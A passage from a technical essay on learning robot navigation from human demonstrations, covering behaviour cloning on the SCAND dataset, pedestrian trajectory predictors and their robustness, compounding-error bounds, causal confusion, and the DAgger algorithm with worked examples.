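The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. Karnan and colleagues note that many ten-second stretches of SCAND contain no distinctive social interaction, and on an empty pavement almost any sensible planner will go where the driver went. Each planner was also given a destination taken from the driver's own path.

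Hausdorff distance is good at finding large differences in route. It would detect a robot that went all the way round a queue when the driver had gone through it, and it picked out the 5 per cent of cases that deserved a closer look. But it ignores time, so a robot that stops to let someone cross and one that cuts in front of them can follow exactly the same path and have a Hausdorff distance of zero. A one-metre threshold is also too coarse to distinguish passing someone comfortably from brushing against their sleeve.

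When a log is played back to test a planner, the people in it follow their original paths whatever the planner proposes, so the test cannot show whether they would have stepped aside, stopped or stared. A plan that differs from the driver's may therefore score poorly even if people would have adapted to it without trouble.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that a demonstration may not be the only acceptable behaviour, and SCAND supports this. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from ten seconds of data which of two drivers was in control. It was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the drivers had recognisably different styles. Both were supposed to be compliant, but one driver's path could fail a strict threshold when compared with the other's.

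Experts also disagree about which paths are better. Sutcliffe, Pineau and Tenenholtz (2015), in *Missteps in Robot Social Navigation*, showed eight roboticists 70 pairs of videos of a powered wheelchair moving among people in a hallway and asked which wheelchair behaved better. On average, 77 per cent of those who expressed a preference chose the more popular video. Random votes from eight people would give an average majority of about 64 per cent, so the experts agreed somewhat, but not enough to treat one path as the right answer.

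Trials with live people gave more mixed results than the playback test. Raj and colleagues had people meet a wheeled robot and a four-legged one head-on, at an intersection and in a narrow doorway, and rate each encounter. With the wheeled robot, the cloned policy scored higher than move_base in head-on encounters (3.63 against 2.66) but lower at the intersection (2.49 against 3.98). The cloned policy was inconsistent on this robot, and in many runs it failed to reach its goal or the researchers had to step in to prevent a collision. A hybrid that used move_base by default and switched to a cloned policy in difficult situations was the most consistent, scoring between 3.48 and 4.06 across all six combinations of robot and setting.

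An earlier trial by Karnan and colleagues had favoured cloning more clearly. Fourteen people met the four-legged robot, first while standing in its way and then while walking towards it. On average, they rated the policy cloned from SCAND 4.39 out of 5 for being considerate, compared with 2.86 for move_base. In the later study, move_base did slightly better than cloning when the same type of robot met people head-on. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the cloned policy, so we can't tell which result is more typical. Together, they show that a policy learned from a log can satisfy people in simple encounters, but a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

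### Do predictors use interaction at all?

A model that has learned how people respond to each other should make better predictions when it knows where the others are. Schöller and colleagues tested this idea, starting with a method that knows nothing about other people. The constant-velocity model assumes that a person will repeat their last step indefinitely. If p(t) is someone's position at time t, their predicted position k steps later is:

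p̂(t + k) = p(t) + k [p(t) − p(t − 1)]

On ETH and UCY, the constant-velocity model's predictions were off by an average of 0.39 metres, while those of two leading neural networks were off by 0.44 and 0.45. Some other networks make 20 predictions, and only the best one counts towards their error. When the researchers gave the constant-velocity model 20 predictions too, by varying its direction at random, its average error was 0.28 metres. The better of two such networks averaged 0.32, although it had the lower error in three of the five scenes.

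They then gave a simple network different amounts of information about a person's twelve nearest neighbours. Its error was 0.42 metres with no information about the neighbours, 0.47 metres with their past positions, and 0.44 metres with their true future positions, which no real predictor could have. The last result is surprising because those future paths already include the neighbours' responses to the person whose path the network was predicting.

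Schöller and colleagues suggest that interactions may be too complex for such networks to learn, or may have little effect on most people's paths. Even if the second explanation is right, interaction could still be very important when it occurs. Suppose that avoiding someone shifts one path in twenty by half a metre. A model that predicted all of these shifts perfectly would have an average error only 2.5 centimetres lower than one that predicted none, but it would be much more useful to a robot.

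*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot planner that still predicts people will move in straight lines at constant velocity. The prediction is the same whatever the robot intends to do, so it leaves out how people might respond to the robot.

Another test checks for collisions instead of measuring average error. Several neural predictors are described as "socially aware" because they combine information about people who are near each other. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tested whether six of them at least avoided predicting collisions. Even with the original data, between 7 and 16 per cent of cases contained a predicted collision, defined as two people coming within 20 centimetres of each other.

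The researchers then used an algorithm to search for small changes to one person's recorded path that would cause a collision in the predictions. Changes averaging 3 to 11 centimetres were enough to raise the collision rate to between 59 and 90 per cent. For one predictor, the algorithm's changes raised the rate from 7.3 to 88 per cent, whereas random changes averaging about 20 centimetres raised it to only 17.6. The algorithm's results are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how often such a predictor would fail in a street. They show, however, that the predictors had not learned a dependable rule for avoiding collisions.

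The learned predictors had still learned something about how people react to each other. In one example, the researchers designed a change on the assumption that the neighbours' predicted paths would stay fixed, but the attack failed because the model moved the neighbours out of the way. A simple social-force model, in which people repel each other according to a hand-written rule, had almost no collisions under changes that defeated the learned predictors. However, it is less accurate at predicting where people go.

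Saadatnejad and colleagues also retrained one predictor on the altered cases, and its collision rate under a weaker version of the attack fell from 37 to 15 per cent. This improvement did not show up in the usual measure, average error on ordinary data, which rose slightly from 0.57 to 0.60 metres.

### Does the partner have to be real?

Some philosophers doubt that live interaction matters as much as these limits suggest. They are responding to interactionists, a movement in psychology that wants studies of how people understand each other to rely less on people who only watch. Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Mindedness*, defend a strong version of this view, in which thinking consists partly of social interaction and "interaction is what turns brains into minds".

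In *Beyond 'Interaction'* (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2017), Schönherr and Westra reply that "ersatz" interactivity works just as well as real interaction. They define interaction as two or more people knowingly affecting each other's actions, and point out that many experiments by interactionists do not meet this definition. In several brain-imaging studies by Schilbach and colleagues, participants exchanged glances with an on-screen character that they believed was controlled by a real person but was actually following a program. A region at the front of the brain that is important for thinking about other people became more active when the character looked at them.

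Cavallo and colleagues later let people make real eye contact through a mirror in the scanner and found activity in the same region. That activity depended on whether people knew the other person was looking at them, even if their eyes did not meet. Schönherr and Westra conclude that, at least for gaze, whether people believe they are interacting matters more than whether they actually are.

The evidence that a scripted character can stand in for a person, which might suggest that a recording can too, concerns activity in one person's brain during brief exchanges of glances. It does not show that two people could get past each other in a corridor if one of them were following a script. Another experiment that Schönherr and Westra describe suggests that it can matter a great deal whether the other person responds. Two-month-old babies watched their mothers on a screen, either live or in a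 replay, and quickly lost interest in the replay.

Schönherr and Westra concede that the precise timing of turns may be impossible to understand without studying real interaction, because nobody can take turns in a monologue. They add that the best explanation of this timing still relies on abilities that researchers discovered by studying individuals. A learner could likewise acquire some parts of interaction from a log, such as how much room people like or how to predict the end of a turn, without learning to handle a whole exchange.

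Their argument also matters when choosing a log. If people respond to what they believe they are facing, a robot with a hidden driver could draw the same responses as an autonomous robot that moved the same way. SCAND's drivers, however, walked about two metres behind their robots with a joystick, so many passers-by could see that a person was controlling the robot.

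## How small errors carry a copied policy away from its data

A policy that copies people can fail even when nobody is around to react to it. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, give the example of a car that learns to steer from recordings of driving in the centre of a lane. A small steering error makes the car drift towards the edge of the road. The recordings don't show how to steer back from there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car may leave the road.

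The initial error can arise because a finite log misses some variations of the task. Santana points out that demonstrations also contain the expert's own mistakes, which a perfect copy would reproduce.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a moment spent blocking someone's way and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the total cost that a policy π can expect over T decisions, and π* is the expert's policy. The error rate ε is the average probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert reaches. An engineer can estimate ε by testing the policy on recordings held back from training. The result is:

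J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The proof takes four steps.

1. Start the learner and the expert in the same situation, and let chance events turn out the same way for both. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same situations and pay the same costs.
2. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t of the expert's trajectory. The probability that their first disagreement comes at step t is then at most ε_t.
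3. After a disagreement, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, so its error rate on the expert's situations no longer tells us anything. At worst, it pays 1 at every step from t onwards while the expert pays nothing. That is T − t + 1 steps, which is never more than T.
4. The extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). Since ε is the average of these T probabilities, they add up to Tε, and the extra cost is at most T²ε.

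One factor of T is the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. Duisterhof and colleagues count only the steps after the mistake and assume the same error rate throughout, which gives an extra cost of εT(T − 1)/2. This is about half as large but still grows with the square of T.

In some problems, a cloned policy does as badly as the bound allows. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one where its cost is exactly (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. A robot choosing between two doors would fit this formula. If it picks the wrong door, the door locks behind it and every step has a cost of 1. Suppose the robot picks the wrong door in a tenth of its episodes and copies the expert perfectly in every other decision. With T = 100, its error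 rate is 0.001, so it would be 99.9 per cent accurate when tested on recordings. If the expert's cost is zero, the robot's average cost is a tenth of 100, or 10, which equals T²ε.

Most mistakes are easier to undo than walking through a door that locks behind you. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a misstep on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. The two differ in *recoverability*, u, which is the most that one wrong action can worsen the outcome if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small on the field and very large on the ridge. But a cloned policy has to recover without the expert, so it may stay lost even on the field if nobody in its log ever strayed from the path.

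### Mistakes that persist

An example by Kääriäinen from 2006, which Ross and colleagues describe, shows how a mistake can persist without any locked doors. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, and is wrong with probability ε. When it runs by itself, it has to use its own previous prediction instead. Over T items, the expected number of mistakes can then reach:

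T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

Predicting which foot a walker will put down next leads to the same formula. The rule is simple: after left comes right, and after right comes left. If the program makes a mistake, it gets out of step with the walker. It then stays out of step, even when it applies the rule correctly, until a second mistake happens to put it right. If p_t is the probability that it is wrong at step t, then:

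p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − ε) + (1 − p_{t−1})ε

The first term covers a program that was already out of step and followed the rule, and the second covers one that was in step and made an error. Starting from p₀ = 0, this gives p_t = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and summing the first T values gives Kääriäinen's formula.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 28.7 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if errors didn't compound. The program's chance of making a mistake rises from 1 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the tenth and 43 per cent at the hundredth.

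The quadratic growth eventually stops. The program makes about 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps and 55 times as many over 100. Over 1,000 steps it makes about 475, only 17 times as many as over 100. By then the program is wrong half the time, as if it were guessing, and it can't get any worse. The general bound reaches a similar limit at ε = 0.01 and T = 100, where T²ε equals 100, the highest total cost possible, so the bound rules nothing out.

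### The case for plain cloning

The T² result became a standard argument for interactive methods such as DAgger, whose performance gap with the expert need only grow linearly with T if mistakes are easy to undo. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that behaviour cloning can also achieve linear growth. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie attribute this improvement to training with the logarithmic loss and measuring error over whole trajectories instead of single decisions.

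A simplified version of the argument needs only a little probability. Suppose the learner chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and that all of them are deterministic, meaning that they always do the same thing in the same situation. The log contains n episodes. Under the logarithmic loss, a candidate that gives a logged action zero probability has an infinite loss, so a single contradiction is enough to eliminate it. A candidate that would depart from the expert in a fraction δ of episodes survives all n with a probability of only (1 − δ)ⁿ. It follows that, with 95 per cent confidence, every surviving candidate departs from the expert in at most ln(20N)/n of episodes. An episode with a departure costs at most T extra, so:

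extra cost ≤ T × ln(20N) / n

With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded episodes, the remaining policies differ from the expert in at most 1.7 per cent of episodes. The extra loss is therefore at most 1.7 when T = 100 and 17 when T = 1,000, a bound that grows in proportion to T.

The older bound still holds, but it keeps ε, the error rate per decision, fixed as the episode length T grows. Longer episodes also give the learner more decisions to learn from. If a faulty episode typically contains one mistake, ε falls as T grows, which cancels one of the two factors of T in the bound.

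Foster and colleagues also showed that online methods, which let the learner act during training, cannot improve on this result without further assumptions about the candidate policies. One reason may be that practice can miss rare situations. If something happens in one episode out of 5,000, a learner that practises for 1,000 episodes will probably never encounter it, even with an expert available to answer questions.

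The linear result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates and to be stationary, meaning that the same rule applies at every step. If each step could have its own rule, the number of candidates, N, would multiply with every step, so ln(N) would grow in proportion to T and the quadratic growth would return.

The result is weaker for stochastic experts, who may act differently in the same situation. No single action can then rule out a candidate, because the expert might have chosen the less likely option. In general, the error falls only with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. As far as one can tell from a log, people behave like stochastic experts. SCAND's drivers, for example, had recognisably different styles.

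Foster and colleagues tested their theory by cloning experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The cloned policies' shortfall did not grow with episode length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. This is good evidence that quadratic growth is not inevitable. It leaves open whether the same holds for a robot in a corridor, because the experts were programs whose behaviour a neural network could represent and whose inputs the learner could see.

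### When actions are continuous

In a game, the learner either presses the same button as the expert or it doesn't, but in a corridor an action may be a velocity. A policy that chooses 1.301 metres per second when the expert chose 1.300 has almost certainly done well, yet a loss that counts only exact matches records an error. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, with n examples of a smooth function, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right answer everywhere and still have an expected error rate of 100 per cent under this loss. Putting ε = 1 into T²ε gives a useless bound, and the argument about eliminating candidates has the same weakness because it also requires exact matches.

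The natural alternative is to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's, but small distances can grow very quickly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this even for systems that seem safe because they are *stable*. If two copies of a stable system start in slightly different places and receive the same actions, the gap between them after t steps is at most Cρᵗ times the original gap, for some constant C and some ρ below 1, so disturbances fade away. The systems in the proof are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them.

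Despite this, they found a family of such problems in which small errors grow exponentially. If the best achievable error on the expert's data is ε_n, the error when the policy acts for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ ε_n, up to a ceiling. A factor of 1.05 per step multiplies an error by about 130 after 100 steps and by about 17,000 after 200. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as it produces a "simple" policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state, ignores the past, and has the same amount and kind of randomness in every state.

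The proof relies on two possible worlds that produce identical recordings. In both, the expert's trajectories never deviate in a certain direction, so the log contains no examples of correcting such a deviation. If the learner's correction has strength r, then with one choice of numbers, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + r in one world and by r − 0.875 in the other. The deviation shrinks to zero only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1.

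Each world's expert knows which value of r removes the deviation in a single step, −1.5 in one world and 0.875 in the other. But the factors by which the deviation is multiplied at each step always differ by 2.375 between the two worlds, so no single value of r can bring both between −1 and 1, where the deviation shrinks. The best compromise makes it grow by about 19 per cent per step in both worlds. Doing nothing would have been safe, because both systems settle down if left alone. In the first world, however, this depends on a link between two directions of movement, and copying the expert's recorded actions cancels that link.

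Simchowitz and colleagues tried several learning methods on a system of this kind. As training went on, the cloned policy got better at predicting held-out recordings and worse at controlling the system. Random actions outperformed every learned policy because the system's stability kept their effects from building up.

If the system is unstable when left alone, like a bicycle, the error of any copied policy can double at every step in the worst case, even if the policy is random or remembers the past. This result requires a system with enough dimensions, and the number required increases slowly with the number of steps, T.

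These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Foster's simulated walker also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning is safe if the expert's behaviour keeps the system stable and the expert's trajectories vary enough to cover the region around the usual path. Knowing how the system responds to actions also helps, because the learner can then reject policies that would destabilise it. A robot's designers usually know a good deal about its wheels and motors, but much less about how a passer-by will respond.

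### Acting in chunks and adding noise

Two common practices in robotics can stop this exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why they work and when they don't.

In *action chunking*, the policy observes the current state, then carries out a short sequence of actions before observing again. This helps in a stable system. A cloned policy that reacts at every step may respond to each small error with a slightly wrong correction, which contributes to the next error. During a chunk, the policy makes no such corrections, so the system's stability has time to shrink the error. Zhang and colleagues prove that if chunks are long enough, which can still be quite short, the error when the policy acts is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, however large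 T is.

One test used a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Success improved drastically when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks of actions. Training the policy to predict several actions helped much less if the robot then carried out only the first. Chunking suited the arm because the policy chose target positions and a separate fast controller moved the arm to them, which made the system stable. Chunking was disastrous for a simulated two-legged runner that had no such controller.

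Chunking makes a robot slow to react to people. A pedestrian registers a change in about half a second, but if someone sidesteps just after a robot looks and begins a one-second chunk, the robot cannot respond until the chunk ends. The theory assumes that the policy's own errors are the only disturbances.

The other practice is to add noise while collecting the demonstrations. The expert chooses an action, the system adds a random disturbance before carrying it out, and the log records the action the expert intended. The disturbances push the system off the usual path, so the log also shows how the expert gets back. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing these trajectories with undisturbed ones, because a learner trained only on disturbed trajectories may not learn the usual path accurately. With such a mixture and smooth behaviour, the error grows at most in proportion to T, even if the system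 is unstable when left alone.

Recording the intended action is crucial. In tests on the simulated runner, policies trained on the disturbed actions failed badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved as much as policies trained with DAgger. The researchers had collected all the data for this method before training began. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than DAgger.

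This is the strongest evidence here that a fixed log can be enough, but the log has to be collected for that purpose. Nobody can now disturb the pedestrians recorded in ETH and UCY. An engineer could add noise to the joystick commands in a new version of SCAND, but the robot would then swerve at random near people. Zhang and colleagues warn that such noise may be undesirable in some practical settings, such as highly dexterous robotics.

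### Misleading inputs

The errors so far begin with a slightly inaccurate policy, but a policy can also predict the expert's actions very accurately for the wrong reasons. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking well in the recordings. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives better.

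Adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. The policies had almost no error on held-out recordings. Once in control, they either failed completely or needed many more demonstrations to match policies without the extra input. In Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but lowered the score.

De Haan and colleagues also point to an experiment in a realistic driving game, where Wang and others compared two policies, only one of which saw where the car had recently been. The policy with this history predicted held-out actions better, scoring 0.83 against 0.99 on a measure where lower is better. But it drove only about half as far and needed human intervention more than twice as often. It also averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the number varied a great deal.

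*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem. It arises because people's actions usually continue for a while. Suppose a driver switches between braking and accelerating once every 50 decisions. A policy that always repeats the last action will be right 98 per cent of the time on the recordings, but it will never switch when it controls the car. The constant-velocity model, which beat leading neural networks at predicting pedestrians' paths, likewise repeats the last observed velocity. High accuracy on recordings can therefore be poor evidence that a policy has learned when to change course.

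Hiding the past from the learner works poorly for interaction, because a policy needs the history to distinguish a "no" that answers a question from one that refuses a sale. The difficulty is keeping the useful history while preventing the policy from repeating itself.

De Haan and colleagues first train one network that works with any subset of its inputs. They then find which subset leads to good behaviour, either by asking an expert about selected situations or by running the policies and measuring their rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead rely on being able to choose the state in which an episode starts. Their method identifies and masks misleading inputs without asking the expert, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never masks an input that influenced the expert. They demonstrated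 it on two simple simulated systems. The copycat paper's method needs only the recordings, because it assumes in advance that the previous action is the misleading input.

### What unlimited data would cure

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the copycat problem is a severe case of covariate shift rather than a problem about causes. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the learner could see everything that influenced the expert, along with the misleading input. Cloning would therefore find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation, including those in which the previous action and the correct action differ. A car that brakes by mistake sees that it has just braked, brakes again, and soon reaches situations that the log does not cover.

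The experiments partly support this view. In some tasks, more demonstrations helped the policies with the extra input, as expected if the problem were a shortage of data. But both sides agree about what happens with a log of realistic size, so what to call the problem may not matter to an engineer in practice.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the situations the learner will reach.

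| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every situation the learner reaches? | What cloning achieves with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | The error rate falls to zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Extra cost of at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | Extra cost can reach the order of T²ε |

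In the Goldilocks regime, C limits how much more often the learner visits a situation than the expert does. If a cloned car spends 10 per cent of its time near the edge of the road and the expert spends 1 per cent there, C is at least 10. With C = 10, u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with 10 under the T² bound. Spencer and colleagues propose to remove the factor C by running the learner in an accurate simulator to see where it goes, then giving more weight to the expert's recordings from those places. The expert doesn't have to answer any further questions, but a simulator of a corridor would have to simulate the people in it.

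They also found that the common benchmarks in imitation research fall into the easy regime, where plain cloning gave excellent results, so success on those benchmarks is weak evidence about harder problems. They suspect that many real problems belong in the Goldilocks regime, but they don't measure how many.

More data would also correct the exponential errors that Simchowitz and colleagues describe in stable systems, but the amount needed could be enormous. In their construction, the error on the expert's data falls as n^(−s/k), where n is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of dimensions in the function that the learner must estimate, and s measures how smooth that function is. With k = 4 and s = 2, this error is proportional to 1/√n. Adding 100 steps to an episode multiplies the compounded error by about 130, so bringing it back down would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

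No amount of data can make up for a policy class too limited to represent what the expert does, or for a log that omits something that influenced the expert. Spencer and colleagues accept that de Haan and colleagues are right about missing influences, which would cause poor performance even with infinite data.

The hand wave in the corridor is a missing influence of this kind. Suppose the expert meets someone at a narrow doorway, and in half of such meetings the other person waves the expert through. The expert goes if waved through and waits otherwise, but the log contains only positions. A policy that matches the log perfectly will go half the time, whether or not anyone waves. It will choose differently from the expert in half of all meetings, and more recordings of positions won't change that.

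One mistaken step can lead to another. In the log, everyone who had started to move forward had seen the other person wave, so they kept going. A policy that takes its own last step as input will learn to keep going too. If it steps forward by chance when it acts, it will keep going as if the other person had waved. Recording the wave would solve this if the policy learned to use it.

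## DAgger: asking the expert about situations the learner reaches

Adding noise to demonstrations shows a learner how to recover from small deviations, but someone has to guess beforehand which deviations will matter. DAgger instead lets the learner act and collects data on the deviations it makes, such as a car's drift towards the edge of the road.

### The algorithm step by step

Ross and colleagues set out the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

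1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. The engineer lets the current policy act for one or more episodes of T steps.
3. The expert gives the right action for every state in those episodes. These answers are labels for training. They don't change what happened, because the learner's own actions moved the system.
4. The engineer adds the new pairs of states and labels to all the earlier data, including the original demonstrations.
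5. The engineer trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.
6. After N rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

In the second round, the cloned car drifts to the right, and the expert labels each state along the way with a left turn. The next policy trains on these examples, so it learns to steer away from the edge of the road. It will have other weaknesses, which show up when it drives. Over the rounds, the data comes to cover the situations that the learner's own behaviour leads to.

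The labels also work against the copycat problem. When a car has braked by mistake, the expert labels that situation "accelerate", so the previous action no longer reliably predicts the next one. But labels can't make up for an influence that is missing from the data, such as the hand wave.

Running the learner in a real corridor would also record how people respond to it, which no earlier log could contain. However, practising on real people has its own difficulties.

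### How much the expert drives

The first cloned policies may be so poor that they spend their episodes in places a better policy would never visit. Ross and colleagues therefore allow the expert to take some of the steps. In round i, the system follows a mixture of the expert's policy π* and the current learner's policy π̂ᵢ:

πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ

At each step of round i, the system carries out the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's action otherwise. The expert labels every state either way. Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that, β can drop to zero immediately or shrink gradually, for example as βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1.

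If β declines slowly, the learner keeps training on states reached with the expert's help, which differ somewhat from those it would reach alone. The probability that the expert takes at least one of T steps is 1 − (1 − β)ᵀ, which is at most Tβ. That probability is small only when β is well below 1/T. With p = 0.9, β is still 0.135 in the twentieth round, so nearly every episode of 100 steps will include some of the expert's actions. The theory requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

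### Why one of the policies must do well

The guarantee comes from *online learning*, the study of how to make a series of decisions when the loss from each becomes known only afterwards. Here, the decision in round i is which policy π̂ᵢ to use, and the loss ℓᵢ(π) is policy π's average error on the states from that round. The engineer has to choose π̂ᵢ before knowing which states it will reach.

An online learner's *regret* is the difference between its average loss and the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A method has *no regret* if this difference has an upper limit γ_N that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows:

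(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N

DAgger always picks the policy that best fits all the data so far, a strategy known as Follow-the-Leader. This strategy has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. γ_N then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

Let ε_N be the second term, the average loss of the best policy in hindsight. The policies π̂₁ to π̂_N then have an average loss of at most ε_N + γ_N, so at least one of them has a loss within that bound. If β was zero, that policy's loss was measured on states it reached itself. Cloning provides no such assurance, because it measures errors only on the expert's states.

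The guarantee is weak when ε_N is large, and ε_N stays large however long training lasts if no single policy in the learner's class can match the expert in all the situations from all the rounds. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to T. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so for most modern policies the theorem gives a reason to expect DAgger to work but doesn't prove that it will.

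### From errors to costs

Let ε now stand for the learner's average error rate in the states that the learner reaches, rather than those the expert reaches. As before, J(π) is the expected total cost over T decisions, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To turn the error rate into a cost, the proof considers episodes that the learner starts and the expert finishes.

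1. Let J_t be the expected cost when the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then J₀ is the expert's cost, J(π*), and J_T is the learner's cost, J(π).
2. The total difference is the sum of the small differences: J(π) − J(π*) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1}).
3. The episodes behind J_t and J_{t−1} differ only at step t. The learner controls both up to that point, so both reach the same states with the same probabilities. At step t, the learner acts in one and the expert in the other. From then on, the expert controls both.
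4. If the learner and the expert choose the same action at step t, the costs are equal. If they choose different actions, the extra cost is at most u. With ε_t as the probability that they differ, J_t − J_{t−1} is at most uε_t.
5. Since ε is the average of the T values of ε_t, those values add up to Tε. The result is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof for behaviour cloning assumes the worst after the learner's first disagreement with the expert. DAgger measures errors in the unfamiliar situations the learner reaches, so its proof counts each mistake once, as adding at most u to the total task loss. Together with the no-regret argument, this gives a policy whose total task loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant.

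### A mistake that the expert can undo and one that nobody can

Whether this improves on the T²ε bound depends on u. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player runs through a stage full of obstacles and gaps. Suppose each decision that gets Mario no further has a cost of 1, and an episode has 150 decisions, about enough to complete a stage.

One mistake is to run up against an obstacle without jumping. An expert who took over would lose perhaps five decisions getting Mario over it. If all mistakes were like this, u would be 5, and with an error rate of 1 per cent the extra cost would be at most 5 × 150 × 0.01 = 7.5. The labels are also useful because they show the learner how to get away from an obstacle.

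The other mistake is to run into a gap, which ends the attempt. Even a perfect expert can't bring Mario back, so a fall at the start loses all 150 decisions. The bound becomes 150 × 150 × 0.01 = 225, which is the same as T²ε and more than the 150 decisions an episode can lose. Asking the expert about a state at the bottom of a gap would teach the learner nothing. The learner needs to act better just before the fall, and ordinary demonstrations already contain many successful jumps over gaps.

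Because u measures the harm done by the worst mistake, a single kind of fatal error makes the guarantee useless for the whole game. DAgger may still help a lot in practice if most of the learner's mistakes are less serious. Ross and colleagues also show that u stays small if the effects of a mistake fade quickly under the expert's control. For example, if the added harm starts at 1 and halves with every step, the total is less than 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, however long the episode.

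### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues presented DAgger in 2011 with three experiments. The policies were linear models, tiny by current standards, but the experiments still show clearly what the expert's extra labels contributed.

The first test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner received the screen reduced to 25 by 19 pixels and chose a steering angle five times a second. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states, and β dropped to zero after the first round. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. The policy trained with SMILe, an earlier interactive method that builds a random mixture of policies, still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after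 five rounds and never fell after 15. The game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which limited the consequences of a fall.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner chose which of four buttons to press, and each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled states. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's policies covered an average of 2,980 units when β dropped straight to zero and 3,030 when it halved every round. They outperformed cloning and two mixing methods, SMILe and SEARN.

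The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck. Ross and colleagues suggest that halving β did slightly better because the expert's occasional actions freed Mario in the early rounds, so the data covered more varied situations. With p = 0.9, learning was much slower.

The third task was to read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue.

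| Training method | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter by itself | 82 per cent |
| Cloning, with the correct previous letter supplied in training | 83.6 per cent |
| DAgger, with the learner's own previous guess | 85.5 per cent |

SEARN did about as well as DAgger here. A wrong guess affects only the clue to the next letter, and the learner can still read that letter's image, so errors have little chance to build up. The gain from interactive training was therefore small.

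The recent theory that favours cloning assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A linear function of 475 pixels could hardly reproduce a human driver's policy, which may be one reason further demonstrations didn't help in Super Tux Kart. A large neural network might have made better use of them.

### Who decides when the expert acts

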